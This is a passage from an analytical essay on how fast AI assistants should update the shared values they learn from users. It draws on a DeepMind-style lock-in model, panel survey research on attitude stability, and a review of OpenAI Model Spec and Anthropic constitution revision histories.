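With the slow assistant, people move only a third as far during the panic as they would on their own. The same goes for a fad, or for an organised campaign that can't keep up its pressure for long. Slow updating also makes faked signals of change, like those that inflated Glicko-2's volatility, harder to sustain. It suits shared values better than Ruth's taste in answers, because a mistake about them affects everyone at once and people may have built laws and long-term plans around them.

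The last column shows the drawback of a low learning rate. The slow assistant resists a lasting moral improvement exactly as much as it resists a panic, because λ depends only on time. Its protection also works only against brief mistakes. If a harmful change lasts 200 steps, users will have moved about 80% of the way to the new values, and their assistants will have learned those values and will then slow the return to the old ones.

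Lock-in may also prevent new values from developing. Tomašev and colleagues interpret users' random changes as experiments with new norms, and find that a high α requires more experimentation for people to keep up. If the assistants draw experimenters back to their earlier views, others will have fewer experiments to learn from. This effect is harder to notice than a slow response to a shock, because nobody can observe the values that people would have tried.

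Under these equations, the better compromise is to update shared values fairly slowly and keep α low. A slow system with little influence would give somewhat outdated answers, but people would remain free to change their values without it. It would also do little to protect them from a panic, a drawback worth accepting unless one trusts the system's old values more than people's current judgment.

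### How fast values change

The choice of rate depends on v, and the model's speed of 0.002 per step is an assumption. At that speed, a steady drift would cross the whole scale from −1 to 1 in 1,000 steps, which is under three years if each step is a day, 19 years if a week and 83 years if a month. A monthly step seems the most plausible for deep moral values, though opinion on some issues has moved much faster.

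Panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people every few years, offer the best evidence on whether individuals change. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared whether people keep updating their views as they learn new things, or settle their views early in life and later give answers that vary temporarily around a fixed baseline. They used 2006 to 2014 panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Across 183 attitudes and behaviours, the results fitted settled views somewhat better.

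Vaisey and Kiley later developed a different statistical test and applied it to more than 500 questions from the survey's three-round panels. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they report even stronger evidence that most answers reflect views people settled before adulthood. In Kalman filter terms, this means that for most questions volatility is low and much of the variation between rounds is noise. An assistant should then give little weight to one surprising remark about an adult's values.

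Under either result, a society's average view can still change as older people die and younger ones with different views grow up, even if no adult changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers replace 2% of adults each year and that support for some policy is 15 percentage points higher among them than among the people they replace. National support then rises by 0.3 points a year. A yearly survey of 1,500 people has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the formula for steady drift gives a best learning rate of about 0.5 per survey. For a single adult whose view is fixed, the rate should keep falling towards zero, so a developer who used one rate for both would get at least one of them badly wrong.

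The DeepMind model can't represent this kind of change because its population never ages, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If adults' views are mostly settled, an assistant that pulls them towards their past views may have little effect, since those views would have changed little anyway. Its influence on teenagers could matter much more, because their views are still forming. The panels cover only one country and predate AI assistants, so this is a hypothesis to test.

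### How developers revise their specifications

Assistants do not learn values only from their own users. Developers also write down how their models should behave, and Tomašev and colleagues add such a document to the model as a fixed point C that draws every assistant's picture towards it:

change in M = λ(V − M) + c(C − M)

Here c is the strength of the document's pull. They use this version to show that a single document can make different groups more alike, even if the groups never interact. It also means that users follow only part of society's movement. The document's pull on users is αc/(λ + c), so the share they follow is w / (w + αc/(λ + c)). With α, λ and c all at 0.1 and w at 0.05, that share is one half. If society moves by 0.4 and stops, users eventually move by only 0.2, and the remaining gap of 0.2 lasts as long as the document stays the same. If society keeps moving in the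 same direction, the gap keeps growing. This lasting gap is closer to true lock-in than anything a slow learning rate produces.

To show how often developers revise these documents, the table lists the Model Spec revisions that OpenAI describes in its release notes from September 2025 onwards, along with the October 2026 revision.

| Date | Days since the last listed revision | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
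| 12 September 2025 | – | Rules for agents that act in the world; a new order of authority among instructions |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Responses to delusions and mania; discouraging emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | False premises; relationships with teenagers; removal of guidance written for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Reorganization around five values; fewer style rules |

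The list may be incomplete, because OpenAI has said it won't publish a blog post for every update. Even so, if each of these revisions had brought the text fully up to date, the text would have been less than three months behind on average. That pace is more than fast enough for values that take decades to change.

However, the dates are little guide to how much the text changed each time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found much rewording, but considered the two similar in philosophy and practice. In its notes, OpenAI attributes the changes mainly to new capabilities, users' safety and public feedback, not to any measured shift in what people value. A company can revise its rules every two months and still have a learning rate near zero for a particular value if nothing prompts it to reconsider that value.

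OpenAI does recognize the opposite risk. One of its criteria for a good specification is that it can change as the company learns "without turning into an unstable moving target". Revising the text also doesn't immediately change the model. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models did not yet fully follow the new version and asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

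Anthropic has made larger changes less often. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company first published a constitution for Claude in 2023, as a set of rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the January 2026 rewrite moved away from a simple list of rules. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the new text favours judgment over rigid rules, which should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. A principle such as "respect people's privacy" can stay the same while its application changes. But part of the updating then moves from the written text, which outsiders can see, to the model's interpretation, which they mostly can't.

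Public feedback could tie these documents more closely to what people value, but organised groups could try to manipulate it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document" and consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, as well as earlier versions of Claude. But an article in Lawfare left open whether outside reviewers would have any real authority to amend the text. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them. For now, each company decides for itself which changes in society's values its specification should follow, and how soon.
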